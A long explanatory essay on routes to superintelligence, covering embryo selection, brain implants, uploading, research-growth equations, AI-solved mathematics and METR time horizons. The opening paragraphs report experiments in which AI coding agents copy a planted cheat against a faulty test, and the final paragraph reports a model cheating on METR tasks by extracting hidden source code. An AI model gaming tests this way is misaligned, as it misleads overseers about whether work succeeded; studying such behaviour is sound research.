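Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. He planted one cheater in each network and left all the code unlabelled. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

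Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In the networks, they kept it down to 12% after three rounds. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning was much less effective once the checker had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so cheating may spread less in ordinary work. Cheating would also be harder in a project like the Fermat proof, where Lean checks every step. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That result may depend on the setting, because Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates'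 cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

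## Enhanced humans: how far a person could be expanded

Under Bostrom's definition, a person could become a superintelligence, and many transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities, hoped to do so. In his 1998 *FAQ* entry, Bostrom listed two routes: uploading, and gradually augmenting the biological brain with drugs, mental techniques, wearable computers and eventually implants. By 2009 he had added better infant nutrition, less pollution and genetic selection. He thought people should pursue such methods vigorously, but suspected that machines would overtake biological brains in the long run.

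### Drugs and wearable tools

Existing drugs do little to improve healthy people's thinking. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in which healthy adults took a stimulant before mental tests. Modafinil improved scores by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, those gains would be about two and three points. By comparison, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that an extra year of schooling adds between one and five IQ points.

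The drugs may help even less on harder tasks. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people the same three drugs, or a placebo, and asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. People spent longer and tried more moves on the drugs, but packed less value. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

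Wearable tools add far more, mostly to memory and calculation. But *AI as IA* distinguishes tools from true enhancements, because a calculator does the mathematics without making its user better at it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind, which would make the distinction much less sharp. Either way, the user has to take in what the tool produces, usually by reading it.

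### Choosing embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs and implant one or more of the resulting embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and give it a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest score for intelligence out of ten would add 11.5 IQ points compared with picking one at random.

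The gain depends on the number of embryos, n, and on v, the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains:

gain = 15 × eₙ × √(v/2)

Here eₙ is how many standard deviations above the average the best of n embryos should be, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula halves v because the genetic variance among siblings is only about half that of the whole population. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the embryos' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a score that explains half of all the variation.

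Real scores were much weaker. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real adults. Their score explained 4.3% of the variation, and choosing the embryo with the highest score gained about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten.

Companies now claim more. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, announced a new model in September. When the company tested it on siblings, the score explained about 19% of the variation in ability, after an adjustment for the unreliability of the intelligence test. Nucleus puts the gain at about 5 points with five embryos and 7 with ten. The formula gives similar results:

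| Embryos | 50% explained (2014 assumption) | 19% explained (Nucleus) | 4.3% explained (2019 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 7.1 |

Later genetic research cut the 2014 estimate by about three-quarters and may since have restored it to around 60%, though that recovery is disputed. A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could tell which embryo would be the smartest. The company said it would appeal. The main US body for fertility doctors had already concluded that the method is unproven and that clinics should not use it yet.

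Even a good score leaves parents with a lot of uncertainty. Karavani and colleagues considered a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. If average parents chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, the child's expected IQ would be 106, but the likely range would be 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* adds that the scores work considerably worse for people of non-European ancestry, and that choosing for several traits at once reduces the gain in each. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* also allowed for embryos that never lead to a birth, using data from two groups of IVF patients, and found that the scores available in 2016 would have raised expected IQ by less than one point.

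A gain of 7 IQ points would move an average child to about the 68th percentile. The best of a thousand embryos, even with the score assumed in 2014, would reach about the 95th. Neither child would be close to the smartest humans, let alone much smarter than them.

Repeated selection could go further. If scientists could turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could breed embryos from embryos without waiting for each generation to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by up to 65 points over five rounds and up to 130 over ten. From a starting IQ of 100, five rounds could produce a person with an IQ of 165, which is within the human range. If IQ follows a bell curve that far out, about 60,000 people alive today score at least that high. Ten rounds could produce an IQ of 230, which would be beyond anyone alive, but IQ ranks people against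 one another, so nobody knows what such a person could do. The child would also need about twenty years to grow up and be educated, and would think no faster than other people.

### Brain implants

Brain–computer interfaces record signals from the brain, and some can also stimulate it. They could speed up a person's communication with machines, but so far they have mainly restored lost abilities. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, had used a 1,024-electrode implant to control a cursor at 8 bits a second. The company's engineers managed about 10 bits a second with an ordinary mouse.

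Implants that decode speech are also slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at around 150 words a minute. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded a paralysed woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, but got about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reached 97.5% accuracy with another patient, at about 32 words a minute.

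Better electrodes can carry more data. Paradromics, a company in Texas, reported in 2025 that its implant had transmitted over 200 bits a second from sheep, by decoding which tones they were hearing. But the sheep only had to listen, whereas a person using an implant has to decide what to send. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people process only about 10 bits a second in activities as different as typing, playing video games and memorising cards. If the brain sets this limit, a faster connection won't raise it. Bostrom made a similar argument about input in his 2014 book, pointing out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second and that the slow part is making sense of them.

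An implant might get round the limit by doing some of the brain's work instead of just carrying messages. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested this idea in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They identified patterns of brain activity that accompanied successful remembering, then used those patterns to stimulate the patients' brains. Performance on memory tests improved by about 35%. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the method may do much less for a healthy person.

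Healthy people would also have to accept the risks of brain surgery, which *AI as IA* lists as scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage. Neuralink co-founder Elon Musk hopes that implants will eventually give people superhuman intelligence by merging them with AI, but he has been much less clear about how this would work. If the AI did nearly all the thinking, it would be hard to say that the person had become smarter.

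### Copying a brain

Uploading would avoid the limits of living tissue, and it is the only way of enhancing a person that could multiply speed and produce copies. In the procedure Bostrom's 2009 essay describes, technicians would cut a brain into slices, scan them and assemble a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections. A computer would then use the map to simulate the brain, with models of how each part behaves. Slicing destroys the original brain, so the person would have to be dead already or die in the process.

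Scientists have mapped only very small brains and small pieces of larger ones:

| Map | Year | Cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
| Human cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2024 | 57,000 | 150 million |
| Fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | over 50 million |
| Mouse cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2025 | over 200,000 | 523 million |

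The map of the piece of human cortex took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so mapping it in the same detail would take well over a million petabytes.

A map also has to be turned into a working model. In 1998 Bostrom thought it "a good bet" that engineers could replace real neurons with much simpler ones. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain using its wiring diagram and very simple model neurons. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that become active when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed, which gives Bostrom's view some support.

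Results from the roundworm, which has 302 neurons, are less encouraging. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched the signals spread. The signals often departed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. A wiring diagram of a human brain would probably leave out something important too.

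An upload would also have to capture an individual's memories and skills, which depend on the particular strengths of that person's connections between neurons, whereas feeding is a behaviour all flies share. In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from general data about mice, so it did not copy any particular mouse or its memories.

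### Why Vinge thought a fast upload was weak

In a mailing-list debate with Finney and colleagues, Vinge wrote on 16 September 1998 that uploading had a "special virtue" because it avoids most people's arguments that superhuman intelligence is impossible. A human brain already works, so a faithful copy should work too. But he thought that if the only change was a faster clock, the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves". Even if they were immortal, they would stay within "the compass of the original blueprint". To the outside world, though, they would still be a form of superhumanity.

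A mathematician who thought a thousand times faster would have the same working memory, interests and blind spots. Her colleagues would receive years of her work every day, and might not be able to tell whether she was thinking better or just for longer. They would learn more from her failures. If she still couldn't solve a problem after a century of her own time, the obstacle was probably something other than a lack of time.

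Memory could also become a limit. She would accumulate a lifetime of memories every month, and nobody knows how many lifetimes of memories a human brain can hold. Engineers could give her more storage, but they would then be changing the design of her brain.

In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom suggested that once an upload existed, it might be possible to improve its architecture and create a strong superintelligence, "functionally superior to human intelligence" as well as faster. Engineers could save a copy, change it, and go back to the saved version if it performed worse, which surgeons cannot do with a living brain. If the altered upload ran at a thousand times normal speed, they could observe a year of its life in under nine hours.

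Engineers could in principle copy a brain neuron by neuron without understanding how it produces thought. But to improve the design, they would need either that understanding or a lot of trial and error, and each failed trial might produce a damaged person.

### Where the human ends

Bailey imagined a "transhuman" who held all human knowledge in short-term memory and had highly efficient procedures for filtering it and coming up with new ideas. He asked where the line falls between an augmented human and a superintelligence, and at what point changes to someone's neural network would make them "something other than 'human'".

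By Bostrom's definition, an augmented human becomes a superintelligence once they are much smarter than the best unenhanced brains in nearly every field. "Much smarter" is vague, so the line is blurred, but a person could cross it and remain human. A child born after many rounds of embryo selection, for example, might be far cleverer than anyone alive and still be obviously human. Ceasing to be human would not be enough to cross the line, since an upload of an average person running at normal speed would have no biological body but only average abilities.

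Michael Lorrey saw the superhuman as a horizon that nobody reaches, and treated each step of advancement as continuous with the one before. He drew a chart of advancement over time on which observers always place themselves in the "human" band, however far they have risen. He thought that as they advanced, they might also apply the word "human" to more primitive forms of life, provided they could communicate with them.

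In a post of 19 September, Vinge instead compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. Someone could argue that the embryo has "simply been enhanced", since the child includes it and develops from it without a sudden break. Vinge thought the change was too large for that description. His example shows that small steps can add up to a very large difference, so Lorrey can't rule out such a difference just by pointing to the steps.

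The comparison is less helpful for judging whether the person survives, because an embryo has no memories or plans and is not yet someone who could recognise the child as a later self. An augmented adult could remember every stage and might reasonably say "that was me". The embryo also doesn't fit well with Vinge's remark about blueprints, because it develops largely according to genes it had from the start. A mind can therefore change enormously within its original blueprint if the blueprint allows for it.

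Vinge's other reason for doubting that identity would persist was that processes in distributed computer systems come and go. If some of them were as powerful as human minds, he found it hard to see the result as "us" just "moving along to better things". Lorrey's chart is based on a single observer who rises steadily. If an upload split into a thousand copies that each learned different things, and some of them later merged, it would be unclear whose progress the chart showed.

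## The rate of discovery

An upload that thinks a thousand times faster and a thousand ordinary copies would both greatly increase research effort. Discoveries may not increase in proportion, because researchers repeat one another's work and the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Growth economists have a formula that covers both effects.

### The knowledge equation

growth of knowledge = δ · S^λ · A^φ

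Here "growth of knowledge" means the amount added in a year. S is research effort, A is existing knowledge, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. If it is lower, some of the extra researchers find things that others would have found anyway. A thousand times the effort gives about 32 times the rate of discovery if λ is 0.5 (1,000^0.5), and about 178 times if λ is 0.75.

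A single fast mind should have a λ close to 1, since it wouldn't unknowingly repeat its own work. The λ for many copies of an AI is harder to estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an argument that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is actually a fall in average ability as the profession grew, because the most able people went into research first. Average ability wouldn't fall as copies were added, but copies tend to have similar ideas, which would lower λ.

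The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect later ones. If φ is positive they help, as calculus helped physicists. If it is negative they hinder on balance, because the remaining discoveries are harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ · S^λ · A^(φ − 1)

The effect of adding research effort depends on φ, which measures how existing knowledge affects the rate of new discovery. If φ is exactly 1, the growth rate of knowledge doesn't depend on A, the amount already known, so a single lasting increase in effort makes knowledge grow faster forever. If φ is below 1, each advance makes the next percentage point of growth harder to achieve, and the boost to growth fades.

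MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and φ = −1.4 for the economy as a whole. They measure knowledge by productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. With these values, research effort that grows by 4% a year raises productivity by 1.25% a year. Suppose effort jumps a thousandfold overnight and then goes back to growing by 4%:

| Years after the jump | Pace compared with normal | Progress so far, in normal years |
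|---|---|---|
| 0 | 178 times | 0 |
| 1 | 29 times | 62 |
| 10 | 3.8 times | 138 |
| 50 | 1.3 times | 214 |
| 100 | 1.05 times | 271 |

Nearly half of the first decade's progress comes in the first year. After a century the world is about 170 years ahead of where it would have been, and the lead has almost stopped growing. Effort would have to keep growing much faster than 4% a year to maintain the early pace.

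### Are ideas getting harder to find?

These values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth rate in various fields with the number of researchers needed to achieve it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

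Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in farming and cancer research. They estimated that research productivity in the economy as a whole halves about every 13 years, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-range AI forecasts. A country would then have to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate.

Other economists dispute this. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), some argue that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce or that the measurements are flawed, while others think that new technologies have become less disruptive and that research is as efficient as ever. The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages, which counts going from two billion transistors to four billion the same as going from 2,000 to 4,000. Someone who counted transistors added per researcher would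 conclude that chip designers had become vastly more productive.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 1998

All these figures are for human researchers, who don't think any faster after they invent a better chip. In September 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about what would happen if the researchers were computers.

Hanson quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky supposed that computers as capable as people take two years to double the speed of computers. The next doubling also takes them two years of their own time, but they now think twice as fast, so only one year passes outside. The one after that takes six months. The total time is

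2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and after four years computing power becomes infinite. In the knowledge equation, this is the case where λ and φ are both 1 and S rises in step with A.

Hanson replied, in the mailing-list debate with Finney and colleagues, that history didn't fit. If all human thinking counted as the effort, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew, yet the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in hardware's doubling time. Counting only hardware researchers didn't resolve the problem, because their numbers had also risen without shortening the doubling time. He doubted that putting many people into computer research in 1700 would have achieved much, and he asked whether anyone had figures.

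Bloom and colleagues later found that the number of researchers grew eighteenfold over about twenty doublings, so each doubling took roughly 16% more effort than the one before. This supports Hanson's point about the past, but it slows Yudkowsky's loop surprisingly little. If each doubling needs 16% more work from researchers who have become twice as fast, it takes 58% as long as the last, and the total comes to about 4.7 years instead of four.

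The assumption that faster thinking is enough to produce a chip is the weaker one, because someone also has to build factories and test the results. Doubling the speed at which designers think doesn't halve the time it takes to build a factory.

Yudkowsky answered the same day that he had meant the scenario as an illustration and that it wasn't plausible as it stood. He said that nothing guaranteed the doublings would continue, and that he had left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. But he defended the principle that once technology can improve intelligence, the speed of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. He thought the human record was then a poor guide.

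Hanson had argued that a faster clock or a cleverer mind makes some kinds of production cheaper once, so world output jumps once, but the jump doesn't make it grow faster afterwards. Computers had in effect been making engineers smarter for decades, but their design problems had become harder too. The table above shows the same pattern, with a large early gain that levels off. Yudkowsky could accept this pattern for a single improvement, because he argued that each improvement would bring about the next.

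They also disagreed about how smooth progress would be. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, predicted that a self-improving AI would get stuck, probably until it understood its own architecture, and would then make "a sharp snap upwards" past human ability. He imagined an AI so badly written that it needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain. If it learned to write itself efficiently, it could maintain its old level of intelligence on only 1% of its hardware and use the rest to become more intelligent. He thought an AI with less spare hardware might stay at about human level for years, but no more than ten.

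Hanson replied that if AI depended on half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was far from true, so progress probably depended on many small insights. He added that past breakthroughs had sped up growth without causing sudden jumps. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, didn't rise a hundredfold in a few years. He accepted that growth might speed up again, but saw little support in history for godlike AI within weeks.

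Language models have so far fitted neither picture very well. Their abilities have come from a few methods that can be described on one page, and from an enormous amount of data, hardware and engineering detail.

### A century in a decade

Yudkowsky's loop can be put in terms of the equation. Suppose that better AI software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. S then rises in step with A, and progress accelerates only if

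λ / (1 − φ) > 1

With the values for the whole economy, the ratio is 0.75/2.4, or about 0.3, so the feedback loop dies out. AI software may be different. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from past improvements in AI algorithms that the feedback could outweigh the diminishing returns, even with no new chips. They recognised that training a new model takes months and that experiments use a lot of computing power, but thought developers might find ways around both.

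MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the thinking done by AI is growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. AI's contribution is still small compared with the human one, but once it catches up, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate, even if the loop doesn't accelerate by itself.

Making a century's progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, roughly doubling each year. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after reaching parity with humans, so it is about ten million times larger after a decade. With that growth, the equation gives more than 300 years of progress.

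A note in their paper shows how much this depends on the formula. The economist Phil Trammell suggested that researchers might do the work that is easiest to share out first, leaving less and less for newcomers to do. The rate of progress could then follow the logarithm of effort. For small changes this looks the same as λ = 0.75, but for large ones it is completely different:

| Increase in effort | Rate if λ = 0.75 | Rate if logarithmic |
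|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 178 times | 6.2 times |
| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times |

Neither column accounts for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that on the logarithmic version their case "no longer seems clear". No country has ever increased its research effort a thousandfold in a few years, so no evidence shows which column is right.

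They also argue that slow fields need not stall overall progress, because overall progress is an average. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth. Some recent growth models cast doubt on this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which doing more of one kind of task can't easily make up for doing less of another, so the slowest tasks are "weak links" that hold back the whole economy. For example, a million new drug designs can't replace one clinical trial. But the paper also describes a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

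The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argued that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that supporters haven't given enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He cited Bloom and colleagues, and argued that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. He also noted that in areas such as chess and weather forecasting, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has risen at a roughly steady rate.

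These are good objections to the claim that growth will accelerate without limit. They are weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who claim only about a century's worth of progress. A feedback loop that ran for three years and then stopped could be enough to produce it.

### What could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues expect any such growth to level off eventually, but say nobody knows when. The bottlenecks they list include shortages of training data, the cost of chips and energy, the limits of today's neural networks, and a deliberate slowdown after an accident or a public backlash. AI may also depend too much on concepts it has learned from people. They suggest remedies for most of these, such as training on simulated data, but can't say how well the remedies would work.

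Some argue that the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle to faster discovery by AI. Human institutions took about four decades to increase the number of researchers sustaining Moore's law 18-fold. An AI company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing more. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, then after about 15 months the company could run all of them for what the original number had cost.

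This comparison is a little too favourable. The 18-fold increase kept progress at the old speed for forty years, and if discoveries come faster, further discoveries will become harder sooner. Artificial researchers would also need more equipment for their experiments, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge.

Testing may be a more persistent problem. An AI can improve itself reliably only if there is a way to tell whether each change is an improvement. This is harder when the system is more capable than the people testing it, and no single test measures a general ability. Mathematics largely avoids the problem because computers can check proofs, and it is also the field where discovery has sped up most clearly.

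### A third of the most-discussed problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and checked when each one fell. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. If the pace held for a full year, it would be 16 times that record and at least 70 times the earlier average. The wave included the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

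Counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find than proofs, don't explain the surge. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade.

A count of mentions measures how much mathematicians talk about a problem, which may reflect its age or the size of its field as much as its importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more. ProofAtlas says its ranking isn't an expert consensus, and it seems odd to have language models set the standard for judging language models. Still, both methods support the same conclusion. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a single OpenAI release in October included 90 of the top 500, mostly from one prompt each.

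AI companies also put effort into famous problems for the publicity, so the rate for the top 100 may be well above the rate for mathematics in general. OpenAI's release gives a less selective figure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company's agents tried about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%). Each solution took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. The company didn't say which problems the agents made no progress on, so nobody can tell whether those problems were harder or just different.

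Counts of solved problems can overstate the rate of discovery. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers' AI agents had "solved" 2,616 problems within days. Many were minor questions about number sequences, and in some cases an agent had correctly proved a mistranslated version of the original problem.

Hanson and Yudkowsky would both expect a burst of results, so even a perfect count couldn't settle their argument. If a new ability has brought a fixed stock of problems within reach, solutions will come quickly and then become rare. If AI keeps improving, it will keep solving harder problems. At the current rate, the remaining 68 problems would last just over a year, so the difference should soon be visible.

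Much also depends on whether solved problems lead to new ones. In an open letter, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues similarly that good conjectures are in limited supply, and that mathematicians have found new ones by struggling with old ones. If so, φ in the equation may be lower for proofs nobody has understood. AI systems may be able to build on such proofs even if people can't, but the letter's signatories want people to understand mathematics too.

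### Research on AI itself

AI research is the field where Yudkowsky's loop would have to start. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give them, so the agents may have improved by more or less than the table suggests.

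Agents have increased the amount of work done. According to Infobae, each researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out that more activity doesn't prove faster scientific progress, and that work that looks finished can need a lot of correction.

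In a survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without, the agents multiply research effort by roughly 1.7. By the knowledge equation, progress is then 1.3 times faster with λ = 0.5, or 1.5 times faster with λ = 0.75. On a separate question, the researchers would have given up 30% of their computing power, which suggests that they find computers harder to spare than colleagues.

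Progress in the models themselves has sped up by less than that, if at all. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of a general index of ability. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods, and most of OpenAI's period came before the surge in agent work. Models that benefited fully from that surge may not be out yet.

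Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes two possible limits on research that OpenAI identified in an earlier report. OpenAI expected tasks that are hard to automate to take up more and more of researchers' time, and it expected computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear. People also still supplied most of the main ideas behind the latest models.

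### From proofs to experiments

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because its open problems are already precisely stated, an attempt costs little, and a computer can check the answer. Theoretical computer science shares these advantages and has seen a similar run of results. In physics, several theories can be consistent with everything known, and only an experiment can show which is right. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens in an unsuccessful attempt at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure shows very little, but even a theory that worked on paper would have needed testing by experiment.

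Thinking can't replace every experiment, so for experimental science the equation needs a term besides S. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect much less acceleration in drug development and high-energy physics than in mathematics.

Biology offers one example of an enormous speed-up. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year. The predictions don't explain why a protein folds as it does or give every detail a drug designer needs. Laboratories still have to check the important ones. AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

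Few fields have a store of data like that, and AI may be drawing scientists towards those that do. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations as those who don't. But the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by almost 5% as AI spreads, because the work moves to areas where data is plentiful. If the extra researchers crowd into the same few areas, λ will fall, and questions that still lack data will go unanswered for longer.

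## How a difference of amount can become a difference in kind

Making a century's worth of discoveries in ten years is a difference of amount, but Bostrom claimed in his 1998 reply to Bailey that a large enough lead in processing power is best described as a difference in quality. One test is whether the weaker side could realistically add enough time, people or effort to close the gap. If it couldn't, the two minds differ in kind for practical purposes, even if humans could in principle simulate the faster one by hand.

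Extra processing power might create such a gap by letting a mind meet a deadline, complete a long chain of steps without a fatal mistake, consider more of a problem at once, or find better methods.

### Deadlines

Suppose a problem takes 10,000 years of human thought. Nobody lives long enough to solve it alone, but a mind a thousand times faster would need ten years. If a career lasts 50 years, every problem that takes between 50 and 50,000 years of human thought fits within one career for the faster mind but not for a person. For a mind only twice as fast, the range is 50 to 100 years. Any lead in speed creates a range like this, and no particular speed marks the start of a new kind of mind.

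The example also assumes that the work is pure thought. If 1% of it is waiting, the ten years become about 110.

Two hundred people could do 10,000 years of thinking in 50 years if they could split it up. But if each step depends on the one before, they would have to work one after another, each reading the notes their predecessors left. Suppose it takes a hundredth as long to understand a piece of work as it took to produce it. Once 5,000 years of work had accumulated, a newcomer would spend an entire 50-year career catching up, so the project could never get past the halfway point.

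In practice people often do much better than that. Physicists took about three centuries to get from Galileo to general relativity, but a good student now learns it in a few years, because textbooks leave out the failed attempts. Mathematicians can also use a theorem without rereading its proof, as the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem did. A deadline therefore creates a lasting gap only where the work is serial and hard to summarise. Nobody knows how many important problems are like that, partly because people would have given up on them.

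### Long chains

A mind with plenty of time can still fail because it makes a mistake along the way. If each step succeeds with probability r, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of getting through k steps is

success = r^k

A mind that gets each step right with probability r = 0.99 completes a chain of 500 steps about 0.7% of the time. A mind with r = 0.999 completes it about 61% of the time. Anyone who watched the two minds do only a few steps would think them equally good.

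| Mistakes | Chance of completing 500 steps | Longest chain at 50% success | Longest chain at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 100 | 0.7% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 61% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 95% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated page of results, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR has used well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software.

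*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates up to February 2026. The last row comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article from May.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
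| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | about 16 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon grew about 1,900-fold. If the formula above applies, models now make ruinous mistakes about 1,900 times less often per hour of work. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The formula also predicts an 80% horizon a little under a third of the 50% one, or about 5 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's figure is about 4 hours, which is fairly close for such a simple formula.

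The recent numbers are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and there were too few harder ones to find its limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

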